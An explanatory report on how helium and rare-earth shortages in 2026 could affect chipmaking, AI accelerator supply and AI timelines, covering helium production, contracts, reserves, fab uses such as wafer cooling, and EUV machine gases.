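# Helium and rare-earth shortages, chipmaking and quantum computing, and what they do to AI timelines

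## How could a shortage of helium or rare earths slow AI?

Chipmaking depends on helium and rare earths. Chip factories blow helium over silicon discs to keep them at a steady temperature while machines cut circuits into them, and many of those machines contain rare-earth metals. Modern AI runs on chips from a handful of these factories, so a long enough shortage of either material could reduce the supply of AI chips and slow AI progress. A much scarcer form of helium cools one type of quantum computer, and a separate argument is that delays in quantum computing would delay AI.

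Supplies of both helium and rare earths were in doubt in 2026. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) reported in March that war in the Persian Gulf had cut off Qatar, which produces about 30% of the world's helium. China had also placed controls on its rare-earth exports. Either event would affect AI through several industries, each with its own stocks, customers and ways of coping with a shortage.

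### Helium-4, helium-3 and the rare earths

Nearly all helium is helium-4, which has two protons and two neutrons in its nucleus, and "helium" without a number means this kind. It collects underground over millions of years as radioactive elements decay, and gas companies separate it from natural gas. Helium-4 conducts heat well, reacts with almost nothing and stays liquid at temperatures where every other element has frozen. Chipmakers, hospitals with MRI scanners and rocket companies buy it. In *Helium and Rare Gases*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, Goodin (2026) estimates that the world produced 190 million cubic metres in 2025, including 81 million in the United States and 63 million in Qatar.

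Helium-3 has one neutron fewer than helium-4. It comes mainly from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the United States produces it at a single site in South Carolina. Goodin puts world production at about 40,000 litres a year, so helium-4 output is almost five million times larger. Buyers want helium-3 mostly for neutron detectors, research and quantum computing. Closing a gas plant in Qatar doesn't reduce the supply of tritium-derived helium-3, and a fab can run without helium-3.

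The rare earths are seventeen metals: scandium, yttrium and the fifteen lanthanides, the elements from lanthanum to lutetium. Most are not especially rare in the ground, but they seldom occur in rich deposits, and they are so similar that separating them takes extensive chemical processing. Neodymium goes into the strong magnets of electric motors, cerium into polishing powders, and yttrium into coatings that protect the insides of chipmaking machines. Gallium and germanium are not rare earths, though they also matter to electronics and news reports often mention them alongside rare earths. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) covers each of the two in its own chapter.

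### From silicon wafer to AI accelerator

A chip factory, or fab, makes many chips together on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Grunewald and Phenicie describe the cycle in *How AI Chips Are Made*. Machines lay down a film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and etching removes the material under the gaps. The fab repeats this for each layer, in a process of hundreds of steps. For the finest patterns, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Helium-4 matters most during etching, when it flows across the back of the wafer and carries off heat.

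A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and encases the good ones. AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Training and running an AI model requires vast numbers of these calculations. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of fast memory chips, sits beside the processor in the same package and feeds it data. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC makes nearly all the processors, mostly in Taiwan, while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the memory. An accelerator cannot ship without its memory, so a disruption at a memory fab in South Korea can delay finished accelerators, just as one at TSMC can.

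### Compute and AI timelines

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI. Researchers often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

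An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI will become good enough at research in 2027 that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. A delay to AI means that a date like this one moves later.

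Such forecasts need some measure of ability. A common one is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation organisation METR that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

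### The chain from material to timeline

For a shortage to delay AI through chips, all of the following has to happen:

1. Supply falls. Producers or exporting countries deliver less of the material than they did.
2. Stocks and substitutes run out. Fabs use up what they and their suppliers have stored, and they find no other seller, no replacement and no way to manage with less.
3. Fabs make fewer wafers than they otherwise would have.
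4. Fewer of those wafers become AI accelerators, because the loss falls at least partly on AI chips or their memory and not wholly on chips for phones and cars.
5. Compute grows more slowly. The missing accelerators must be ones that data centres could have powered and used; chips that would have sat in a warehouse waiting for electricity are no loss.
6. A given ability arrives later.

A running fab consumes helium-4 every day, whereas the neodymium in a motor lasts as long as the motor does. A magnet shortage would therefore mostly delay new machines and spare parts. Fabs that already have their equipment could keep running for some time, but expansion would be delayed. Rare-earth polishing powders and worn coatings are exceptions because fabs have to keep replacing them.

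The step from compute to ability is the hardest to quantify. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute and its algorithms, and that algorithms improve through experiments that also use compute. From these assumptions and the steady growth of both compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon. They also assume that there is no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips, but this is open to dispute. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimates that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, by a factor of about 1.7. If that continues,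 progress may depend less on the number of new chips, though AI systems doing research also need chips.

### How the effect can disappear on the way

Early in the outage that cut off Qatar's helium-4, the consultant Phil Kornbluth estimated in Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium* that the world had lost 30% of its capacity. It had started with a surplus of about 15%, so it was left roughly 15% short. Suppliers ration helium in a shortage, giving hospitals and chipmakers high priority and party balloons the lowest. In the United States, by Goodin's figures, balloons and airships use 17% of all helium-4 as lifting gas. If the rest of the world used it in similar proportions, cutting supply to those users alone could cover the shortfall without reducing supply to chipmakers.

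That result is sensitive to the size of the surplus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI economy runs on helium*, cites figures from the credit-rating agency Moody's that put 2025 supply at about 184 million cubic metres and demand at 170 million. Losing 30% of that supply would leave a gap of about 24% of demand, more than the helium used in balloons could cover.

Suppose a shortage makes fabs produce 5% fewer wafers, a figure invented for this example. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI accelerators took only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production (processors, as opposed to memory) in 2025, so TSMC could keep supplying them in full by making fewer phone chips. Memory would be harder to divert from other customers, because the same four companies already took more than 90% of all HBM. Suppose, then, that accelerator output also falls by 5%. OpenAI, Anthropic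 and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and they could try to outbid other users for the remaining chips. If they succeeded, other companies would have fewer chips for uses such as chatbots and advertising systems, and the most capable models might still arrive on schedule.

A local shortage can also be much deeper than the world average. South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix are based, imports about 65% of its helium from Qatar, according to a Fitch Ratings report that Chan cites. A Korean memory fab without large stocks could face a cut far bigger than 15% until suppliers find spare gas elsewhere and move their containers to it.

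### The route through quantum computers

A quantum computer calculates with qubits, which, unlike ordinary bits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. In a superconducting quantum computer, each qubit is a small circuit that works only near absolute zero (−273 °C). Liquid helium-4 can cool a machine to within about a degree of absolute zero. To get within a hundredth of a degree, engineers use a dilution refrigerator, which removes heat by mixing helium-3 into helium-4. About 40,000 litres of helium-3 are available each year, and it is also used in neutron detectors, so the refrigerators could become scarce or expensive.

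The argument is then that fewer refrigerators would mean fewer or later quantum computers, and therefore slower AI. It depends mostly on the last step, from quantum computers to AI. A shortage that limits chipmaking reduces the supply of something AI companies already use and want more of. But according to Epoch AI, ordinary accelerators power every frontier AI product, so delaying quantum computers would take away no compute that AI has now. The delay could slow AI only by postponing some future benefit, such as faster training or simulations that lead to better chips, and anyone making the argument has to show that this benefit would have come soon enough to affect the timeline in question. Some quantum computers, such as those that use trapped ions, also don't need these refrigerators.

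### Three claims that often appear as one

Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* quotes David Pan of Moody's describing the danger to the AI economy in April 2026: "tokens run on GPUs and GPUs depend on Qatari helium". (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) He also called helium a "critical, irreplaceable input" when speaking to Lichtenberg. Remarks like these combine three claims that someone could accept or doubt separately: that helium has no substitute, that its supply is at risk, and that losing it would delay AI.

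Whether helium can be replaced depends on the use and the price. Goodin writes that nothing replaces it for cooling below about −256 °C, but that other rare gases can where the user only needs an inert atmosphere. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), the physicist Moses Chan suggests neon for drawing heat away from chips, but thinks it might cost 10,000 times as much. For this use, "no substitute" therefore means none that anyone would pay for in normal times. Even without a substitute, users can re-engineer equipment to get by with less helium, as the chemist Sophia Hayes points out in the same article.

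The risk to a material's supply can change even when its chemistry does not. The US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials in October 2026. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) explains that, to qualify, a material must serve an essential function in an energy technology and face a high risk of supply disruption. The USGS had put helium on a similar list in 2018, then dropped it from later ones because domestic supply looked secure, although helium had become no easier to replace. A material can meet both of the department's criteria even if losing it would not delay AI at all, because the criteria do not cover effects on AI.

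A claim that a shortage will delay AI needs evidence from the whole supply chain, because a material can be irreplaceable and its supply disrupted without causing a crisis for chipmakers. Jong-hwan Lee, a professor of semiconductor devices, told Chan in March 2026 that current processes have no viable replacement for helium in cooling wafers, and Qatar had stopped producing it. Yet the experts Chan interviewed thought a full-blown helium crisis unlikely, since suppliers give chipmakers high priority. Helium also makes up less than 1% of the cost of a processed wafer, according to the consultant Mike Corbett in Scientific American, so a fab can bear a doubled price. But a fab can buy helium only if a supplier has some to sell, and Lee also warned that disruption to just a handful of materials could destabilise the entire process, because each stage depends on the one before.

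A helium shortage could delay chipmaking even if a substitute exists. Corbett says a fab cannot easily change even its helium supplier without months of testing to requalify the gas. A different gas would presumably take at least as long to approve, and a fab that ran out of helium before then would lose wafers.

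## Where does helium come from, and why can its output not rise quickly?

Companies produce nearly all helium-4 as a by-product of natural gas. Helium output therefore depends mostly on how much gas they produce and where they send it, and a helium shortage does little to change either.

### From radioactive rock to a gas field

Uranium and thorium in the Earth's crust decay by emitting alpha particles, which are helium-4 nuclei and become helium gas once they pick up electrons. Each uranium-238 atom emits eight alpha particles as it decays to lead. But uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so rocks need many millions of years to produce a useful amount of helium.

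Most of this helium seeps up into the air, where it makes up only about five parts per million. That is too little to be worth extracting, although companies do get neon and argon from air. Some of the helium collects under a layer of salt or other dense rock, often in the same reservoir as natural gas.

The gas in such a reservoir may contain several per cent helium or almost none. A common rule of thumb is that extraction is profitable above about 0.3%. Qatar's gas contains only about 0.04%, but Qatar cools much of it to about −162 °C to make liquefied natural gas (LNG) for export. Methane becomes liquid at that temperature and helium does not, so the leftover gas is much richer in helium. LNG sales already pay for most of the cooling.

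### From the field to the fab

Other large plants similarly chill natural gas until the methane and most of the nitrogen turn liquid, which leaves "crude" helium that is 60% to 80% pure. More cooling and filtering produces what the US industry calls Grade-A helium, which is at least 99.997% pure. Smaller plants often skip the deep cooling and use membranes or absorbent materials, and their product is usually about 98% pure. Fabs typically ask for 99.999% or 99.9999%, so their suppliers may have to purify even Grade-A helium further.

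To send helium overseas, producers cool it to −269 °C, which turns it into a liquid with about 1/740 of the gas's volume. It travels in insulated tanks the size of a 40-foot shipping container. One model in Linde Engineering's *Helium Solutions* has a volume of about 41,000 litres, enough for roughly 27,000 cubic metres of gas. Qatar's 2025 output would fill about six of these a day. Fortune (2026) reports that each container costs about $1 million, around three times the value of the helium inside at 2025 prices, so companies keep few spares.

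A container can also hold liquid helium for only a limited time before it has to vent gas. News reports usually put the limit at about 45 days, or between 35 and 48. Manufacturers' figures are similar or somewhat longer. Linde Engineering gives a holding time of more than 48 days for one model when the air outside is at 30 °C. For another, it promises at least 40 days and says the time can exceed 60 in good conditions. A jacket of liquid nitrogen around the helium absorbs most of the incoming heat, but the rest slowly boils the helium. The pressure rises until a valve opens at about 5.7 bar and lets gas out.

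A container of liquid helium starts to vent after roughly 45 days, which leaves less helium in the tank but doesn't affect its quality. (Lichtenberg, who gives the 45-day figure, writes that the helium "begins to degrade".) According to Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock*, a voyage normally takes about a month and a detour around Africa adds 10 to 14 days, so a container that takes the detour may arrive just as it starts to vent.

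Because of these limits, a chipmaker that says it has several months' stocks of helium is unlikely to hold all of it on its own site. Moody's, cited in SupplyChainBrain's *War Shortage of Helium Looms for Hi-Tech Manufacturers, Others*, assumes that such figures include helium that gas companies have contracted to deliver.

### Who produces it

The United States and Qatar together produce about three-quarters of the world's helium. The table combines Goodin's estimates for 2025 with capacity figures from a longer USGS survey, *Helium* (Goodin, 2026).

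| Country | Output in 2025 (million m³) | Share of world output | Capacity at end of 2023 (million m³ a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81 | 43% | 194 |
| Qatar | 63 | 33% | 72 |
| Russia | 18 | 9% | 31 |
| Algeria | 11 | 6% | 50 |
| Canada | 6 | 3% | 9 |
| China | 3 | 2% | not listed |
| Poland | 3 | 2% | 3 |
| South Africa | under 0.5 | under 1% | 1 |
| World | 190 | | 360 |

The country figures add up to 185 million cubic metres, and Goodin rounds the world total to 190 million. Qatar's share is a third of either total, slightly more than the 30% that many news reports give.

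World helium capacity is nearly twice output, but most of the spare capacity cannot be used in a shortage, because the figure includes plants on standby and because a plant can extract only the helium in the gas that reaches it. Algeria could process 50 million cubic metres a year but produced only 9 million in 2023. It was sending more of its gas to Europe through undersea pipelines, partly because of the war in Ukraine, and that gas bypassed the helium plants. Australia's only helium plant closed in late 2023 when its gas supply ran out.

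The US Department of Energy says the country's helium extraction plants are at their limits (McDermott and St. John, 2026, *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*), yet US output is well under half of the capacity in the table. Both can be true if much of the idle capacity is in the wrong place or lacks gas to process, as in Algeria.

### Why a higher price brings so little more

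Economists call this by-product supply, meaning that demand for another product sets the amount produced. The following example, with invented figures for the plant, shows how weakly this supply responds to price.

Suppose an LNG plant processes 10 billion cubic metres of natural gas a year, and the gas contains 0.04% helium. That is 4 million cubic metres of helium, of which the plant recovers 90%, or 3.6 million. At $12 per cubic metre, Goodin's estimate of the base price in 2025, the plant earns about $43 million a year from helium. If it sells the natural gas for 30 cents per cubic metre, it earns about $3 billion a year from natural gas.

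If the price of helium doubles to $24, the owner earns another $43 million, which raises total revenue by only 1.4%. Producing more gas would take new wells and another liquefaction line, which cost billions of dollars and take years to build, and nobody would do that for an extra 1.4%. The owner might instead adjust the helium unit to recover 92% of the helium rather than 90%, which would raise output by about 2%, to 3.68 million cubic metres.

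The same link makes helium output vulnerable to events in the gas market. If LNG tankers cannot sail, the plant has to stop once its storage tanks are full, and its helium production stops too, however much chipmakers would pay.

Some helium producers respond to the price. A few companies drill for gas that is mostly nitrogen or carbon dioxide, where helium is the valuable part. But such projects tend to be small, and new wells often only replace old ones. Four new helium operations started in the United States in 2024, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Helium* (2025), and Goodin counts six more in 2025. Yet American output stayed nearly flat, at 81 million cubic metres in 2023, 80 million in 2024 and 81 million in 2025.

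World helium output grew from 157 million cubic metres in 2019 to about 190 million in 2025, or roughly 3% a year, and Qatar provided more than half of the increase. But producers cannot raise output much within months, so in a sudden shortage most of the adjustment has to come from existing stocks and from buyers who use less. According to Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin*, many research institutions bought recycling equipment after earlier shortages and now need less new helium.

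### Contracts, spot prices and rationing

Fabs rarely buy helium from the company that extracts it. Producers sell most of it to a few industrial gas companies, such as Linde and Air Liquide, often under contracts of ten years or more. The gas companies own or lease the containers and sell to fabs and hospitals under separate contracts. The spot price applies only to the helium left over for immediate sale.

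Helium isn't traded on a public exchange, so even the ordinary price is an estimate, and it varies a lot between buyers. In 2023, American exporters received an average of $18.53 per cubic metre for helium shipped to South Korea and $11.56 for helium shipped to Belgium, according to Goodin's figures.

In a shortage, the spot price of helium rises first and most, so it can greatly overstate the cost increase for a fab that buys mainly under contract. *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) cites a Fitch Ratings estimate that a severe shortage could raise spot prices by 50% to 200%, while contract prices might rise by 20% to 40% when the parties renegotiate. If a fab buys nine-tenths of its helium under contract, and its contract price rises by 30% while the spot price triples from the same starting level, its average cost rises by 47%.

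A contract does not guarantee delivery, however. Most contain a force majeure clause, which frees the seller from its obligations when an event outside its control prevents delivery. Airgas, a subsidiary of Air Liquide, invoked such a clause after Qatar's output stopped in March 2026. Suppliers then put customers "on allocation", so each receives only a percentage of its usual volume. The American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor buys helium from three suppliers, and Marketplace reports that one of them has restricted its allocations.

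A fab with an allocation of 80% has to buy the other 20% on the spot market, draw on its stocks or use less. Because contract prices stay fairly stable, suppliers decide who gets most of the helium, and only the remainder goes to whoever will pay most. This favours chipmakers, which suppliers treat as priority customers, but a fab without a long-standing contract could struggle to buy enough at any price.

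### Caverns and the Federal Helium Reserve

Helium can be stored far longer as a gas in underground salt caverns than as a liquid in containers, because thick salt hardly leaks. In July 2025, Linde opened a cavern at Beaumont, Texas, that can hold more than 85 million cubic metres, according to Moody's figures cited by Lichtenberg. That is about 16 months of Qatari output. Air Liquide has a cavern in Germany that Aris puts at around 47 million cubic metres.

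These figures are capacities, and the caverns may hold much less helium. By Moody's figures, world supply exceeded demand by only about 14 million cubic metres in 2025, so Linde could hardly have filled the Beaumont cavern by March 2026 unless it moved in helium already stored elsewhere. Helium from a cavern also has to be liquefied and loaded into a container before it can reach a fab in Asia, so the number of liquefiers and containers limits how fast it can get there.

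The US government once owned a much larger store, the Federal Helium Reserve. Congress created it in 1925 to secure helium for airships, and banned exports, according to SupplyChainBrain. From 1962 to 1973 the government bought more helium and stored it in the Cliffside Field, a partly depleted gas reservoir near Amarillo, Texas. By the mid-1990s the reserve held about a billion cubic metres, several times the world's annual output today.

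Congress then ordered the sale of most of the helium in 1996. Goodin describes the final stages, which the Helium Stewardship Act of 2013 set out. The government held auctions for private buyers from 2014 to 2018. From 2019 it sold only to federal users, and it was supposed to dispose of everything by September 2021, but the pandemic and then a lawsuit delayed this. At the end of 2023 the field and its pipelines held 90 million cubic metres, of which the government owned 52 million and private companies 38 million. The industrial gas company Messer bought the system in 2024.

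The sale did not include the unit that purifies the field's helium. Another company owned that unit, and the lease on it expired in August 2024. A court in Amarillo let the field's new owner keep running the unit, but the two sides still had no agreement at the end of the year, the U.S. Geological Survey reports.

The government lost the power to decide who gets the reserve's helium in an emergency when it sold the reserve, but the helium is still available to the market. The reserve could never have replaced Qatar's output on its own. From 2019 to 2023, withdrawals from the field ran at 14 to 25 million cubic metres a year, at most 40% of what Qatar produced in 2025, and ordinary customers were already relying on them.

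American output figures have depended on this store. In 2023 companies sold 81 million cubic metres of helium but recovered only 64 million from natural gas, and the other 17 million came from storage. Recovery from natural gas had fallen every year since 2020, when it was 72 million. If net withdrawals continued at the 2023 rate, the helium in the field would last about five years, and new American plants would have to replace those withdrawals just to keep output level.

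### New supply in Russia, Qatar, Oman and Wyoming

Russia has the most unused potential. The state company Gazprom designed its Amur complex in the Russian Far East to produce 60 million cubic metres of helium a year, almost as much as Qatar, from three equal production lines. The first line started in autumn 2021, but a fire and explosion shut it down from January 2022 until September 2023. Another fire and the war in Ukraine delayed the other two lines. In 2025 all of Russia produced 18 million cubic metres, less than a third of Amur's design capacity.

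European Union and United States sanctions also ban imports of Russian helium, and most of Gazprom's helium goes to Asian countries such as China and India. According to Lichtenberg, Moody's thinks lifting the sanctions could raise supply significantly but is unsure how soon. Russia could also keep more helium for itself. McDermott and St. John report that it introduced temporary export controls in April 2026 to protect its domestic supply.

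Before the war in the Gulf, Qatar planned to open a fourth helium plant by 2027, with a capacity of 38 million cubic metres a year. The plant would add a lot to world supply, but it would not spread the risk, because its helium would leave through the Strait of Hormuz like the rest of Qatar's exports.

Oman's LNG port at Sur is outside the strait. *Oman LNG announces helium project* (MEED, December 2026) describes a proposed plant there with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes a year. That is about 5.9 million cubic metres, less than a tenth of Qatar's 2025 output.

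Wyoming produces about 20% of the world's helium, according to Marketplace, and Blue Spruce Operating plans another plant there to process helium and natural gas. Marketplace doesn't give the plant's capacity or opening date. Smaller projects can also add supply. Canada's output rose from 1 million cubic metres in 2021 to 6 million in 2025 after companies built a series of plants.

None of these projects could have replaced Qatar's helium within a few months. Existing producers with spare output can respond sooner if they have containers to ship it in. The consultant Phil Kornbluth estimated in Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026) that other sources could eventually offset more than half of the Qatari loss, once companies had moved containers to the replacement helium.

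### What the critical-material listing changes

The US Department of Energy listed helium as a critical material on 23 October 2026. In *Energy Department Designates Helium as Critical Material to Strengthen American Manufacturing* (2026), the department argues that world demand is growing faster than production, and that limited refining capacity and slow permitting hold back American output. The claim about demand may prove right in future, but it does not describe the market just before the war. Supply exceeded demand in 2025 by Moody's figures, and Goodin estimates that the base price fell from about $14 per cubic metre in 2023 to $12 in 2025.

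The department left helium off its 2023 list because its assessment covered only materials that end up in the finished product. Helium is used to make chips but does not become part of them. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Final Determination on 2023 DOE Critical Materials List* (2023) still acknowledges that a helium disruption could affect semiconductor production. The new listing therefore reflects a wider view of what counts as critical, as well as the events of 2026.

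The listing makes more federal financing available to helium producers and commits the government to closer monitoring, according to McDermott and St. John. According to the 2023 notice, the department has used its list to set research priorities and to help decide which projects could apply for the 48C investment tax credit. For critical materials, that credit covers processing, refining and recycling, so it could apply to a purification plant but not to a new well. Eligible projects are not guaranteed any money. The announcement contains no plan for a new stockpile and no change to the permitting rules that it describes as a cause of slow growth.

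The United States depends very little on Qatari helium. It exported 38 million cubic metres in 2025 and imported 8 million, and Qatar supplied 28% of imports from 2021 to 2024. At that share, Qatari helium would cover about 4% of American consumption. The memory and processor fabs that AI depends on are mostly in South Korea and Taiwan, which bought about 4 million and 3 million cubic metres of American helium in 2023. Federal support for American producers would help those fabs only if it led to more exports or let them buy more helium from other countries.

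## What do chip factories use helium for, and can they use less?

Chip factories use helium-4 to cool wafers, to carry and flush out other gases, and to find leaks. How far a factory can cut back depends on which of these uses takes most of its helium, and published figures on this are poor.

Surya Iyer, president of Polar Semiconductor, estimates that 40% to 50% of the machines in a fab use helium, across hundreds of steps, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026). Polar makes power and sensor chips, so the share may differ in fabs that make AI processors or memory. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to USGS Request for Comment on Helium Supply Risks* (2023) lists more uses and argues that many have no substitute. But the association was asking the government to give chipmakers priority in a shortage, so it had a reason to stress how little helium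 they could spare.

### Cooling the back of the wafer

A plasma etcher fills a near-vacuum with electrically charged gas and pulls the ions onto the wafer, where they cut away exposed material. Most of the ions' energy turns into heat. Enigmatic Consulting's *HDP Reactor Implementation Issues* gives the power as 500 to 1,000 watts for a 200 mm wafer in a deposition machine that bombards wafers similarly. Edwards' *cooling and particulate challenges for next generation atomic layer etch technologies* gives a heat load of 8 to 15 kilowatts for etching 3D NAND, flash memory with many stacked layers.

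The wafer cannot easily lose this heat. The gas above it is too thin to carry much away, and the wafer touches its holder, called the chuck, only at scattered points. According to Enigmatic Consulting, the wafer would have to get hotter than 500 °C to radiate the heat away, which is too hot for many processes. Helium provides another route:

1. Ions heat the front of the wafer, and the heat passes through the silicon to the back.
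2. The machine feeds helium into the narrow gap between the wafer and the chuck, at a pressure of 5 to 10 torr, or around 1% of atmospheric pressure.
3. Helium atoms pick up energy from the wafer and pass it to the chuck.
4. A liquid flowing through the chuck carries the heat out of the machine.

Even at 10 torr, the helium pushes the wafer up with about 75 times the wafer's weight, so the chuck has to hold it down, usually by electrostatic attraction. *A Fast Numerical Method for Determining the Pressure Distribution in Electrostatic Chucks* (McInerney, 2014) explains that some helium still leaks out at the wafer's edge, and that the resulting pressure drop can make the cooling uneven. Uneven temperatures reduce the number of good chips, so *Design optimization of semiconductor manufacturing equipment using a novel multi-fidelity surrogate modeling* (2024) treats helium pressure as one of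 the main variables in designing a chuck.

### How much better is helium than other gases?

The usual argument for helium is its thermal conductivity. The values below, in milliwatts per metre per kelvin at about 27 °C, come from Engineers Edge's *Thermal Conductivity of Gases Chart*.

| Gas | Thermal conductivity | Compared with helium | Main drawback behind a wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 186.9 | 1.19 | Flammable and reactive |
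| Helium | 156.7 | 1 | Supply |
| Neon | 49.8 | 0.32 | Price |
| Nitrogen | 26.0 | 0.17 | Can react in the plasma if it leaks |
| Argon | 17.9 | 0.11 | Can add to the ion bombardment if it leaks |

By this measure, helium is almost nine times as good as argon. But these figures apply to a gas whose atoms collide mostly with each other. At 10 torr, a helium atom travels roughly 14 micrometres between collisions. The gap under many wafers is similar, so atoms often cross from wafer to chuck without hitting another atom.

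When a gas is that thin, the heat it carries is proportional to αp/√m, according to *Measurement of the thermal accommodation coefficient of helium* (2024). Here p is the pressure, m is the mass of an atom, and α is the fraction of the possible energy exchange that takes place when an atom hits the surface. An argon atom is about ten times as heavy as a helium atom, so if p and α were the same for both gases, helium would carry about √10, or 3.2, times as much heat. But *Vacuum Technology for Superconducting Devices* (2015) gives typical values of α as 0.4 for helium and 0.9 for argon, which reduces the ratio to 3.2 × 0.4/0.9, or about 1.4.

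That figure is rough, because the values of α are for ordinary technical surfaces such as steel and the formula assumes that the colder surface exchanges energy perfectly. The gases' ordinary conductivities matter more in a wider gap or at higher pressure. Still, helium's advantage over argon in a chuck is probably much less than ninefold.

Equipment makers have considered other gases for cooling wafers. HORIBA's *Wafer Back Side Cooling System GR-300 Series* describes a controller for both helium and argon, and the patent *Wafer cooling device* allows for hydrogen, helium, argon or nitrogen. Silicon Semiconductor's *IDTechEx looks at sustainable helium use* says that helium has no viable alternative in wafer cooling, which is too strong as a claim about physics but more reasonable for a fab that has tuned its machines to helium. If another gas removed heat half as well, the fab would need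 a colder chuck or about half the plasma power to keep the wafer at the same temperature. With half the power, etching could take about twice as long.

### Carrying gases, flushing chambers and finding leaks

In deposition, a machine builds up a thin film from reactive chemicals. Because helium doesn't react, it can carry the chemicals' vapour into the chamber, dilute it, and flush out what remains afterwards. Nitrogen and argon are cheap and also unreactive in many processes. They can replace helium more easily for flushing than for carrying vapour, because a carrier gas is present while the film grows and can change its thickness or quality.

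Helium also cools wafers in load locks, the small chambers through which wafers enter and leave a vacuum. Load locks contain no plasma, so replacing helium with another gas causes fewer problems there. The patent *Method and apparatus for cooling semiconductor wafers* describes using argon to cool finished wafers in a separate chamber.

Some older lithography equipment also used helium for flushing. Machines that print with deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength than EUV, get it from a laser, and helium cooled and flushed the optics that keep the laser's wavelength steady. Nitrogen was a poor replacement because temperature changes bend light more in nitrogen than in helium. Yet *Advances in DUV light source sustainability* (Roman, Kanawade and colleagues, 2017) reports that the laser maker Cymer reduced and then eliminated its helium use. Engineers can therefore sometimes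 redesign a machine to work without helium, even when it relied on the gas's physical properties.

To find leaks, a technician typically pumps the air out of a chamber, sprays helium around its joints and watches a detector on the vacuum side. Helium works well because its atoms slip through tiny gaps and air contains very little of it. The test needs only small amounts. Some detectors can use a non-flammable mixture of hydrogen and nitrogen instead.

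### Does helium cool EUV machines?

Technical sources describe hydrogen as the gas inside ASML's EUV machines, although many news reports in 2026 said that helium cools them. Engineers at ASML and their colleagues write that EUV light travels through thin hydrogen gas (van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues, in *EUV-induced hydrogen plasma*). According to the vacuum-equipment company Edwards, hydrogen absorbs little EUV light, removes heat well and keeps tin from the light source off the mirrors (Bailey, 2023, in *Hydrogen Recovery in EUV Lithography*). Among the news reports, Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* calls helium the only gas suitable for cooling the machines, and Zafar (2026), in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*, also says that helium cools them.

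Each EUV machine uses about 600 litres of hydrogen a minute, or about 315,000 cubic metres over a year of continuous running. If the machines ran on helium instead, 200 of them would use a third of the world's annual helium output.

Hydrogen also controls the wafer's temperature, according to DSPE's *Fast contactless hydrogen valve for wafer stage application*, which describes a valve that ASML developed. *Thermal Control Systems in Projection Lithography Tools* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes hydrogen behind the patterned mask and liquid cooling in the chuck that holds it. It also mentions a helium layer behind the wafer, so some designs may use a little helium there. *EUV tools* (Landoni, Succi and colleagues, 2015) lists the most common gases in EUV machines as hydrogen, nitrogen, argon and clean dry air. Helium's clearest link to these machines is leak detection, which Pfeiffer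 Vacuum's *EUV (Extreme Ultra Violet) Lithography* recommends for checking that they are airtight.

Forecasts of helium demand depend partly on whether EUV raises or lowers helium use per wafer. Tom's Hardware argues that use per wafer is rising as fabs adopt EUV. But one EUV exposure can replace several exposures on older machines, and each of those exposures needs its own etching, so EUV could reduce helium use for those layers. Growth in etching power and in the number of layers could still push the total up.

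### Does it cool superconducting magnets?

Liquid helium cools the superconducting magnets in many MRI scanners, and *The Helium-Semiconductor Dependency Function*, a post on the blog Leading So People Will Follow, says modern fabs need these magnets too. The Semiconductor Industry Association does not include them in its list of helium uses, even though the list is in a document meant to show how much chipmakers depend on helium. Some companies that grow silicon crystals use superconducting magnets to steady the molten silicon, but this happens before the wafers reach a fab.

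The blog post also mentions cryopumps, which fabs use to create a vacuum by freezing gases onto a cold surface. The pumps' refrigerators circulate the same helium in a sealed loop, so they need only occasional refills.

### How much helium does a wafer take?

Nguyen (2026) estimates that an advanced wafer takes roughly $10 of helium and is worth about $15,000. This is the most precise figure in circulation, but the article it comes from, *What helium reveals about the next chip shortage*, written for the software company Kinaxis, gives no source for it. The article also says that around 80% of the world's helium passes through the Strait of Hormuz, which cannot be right because Qatar produces only a third.

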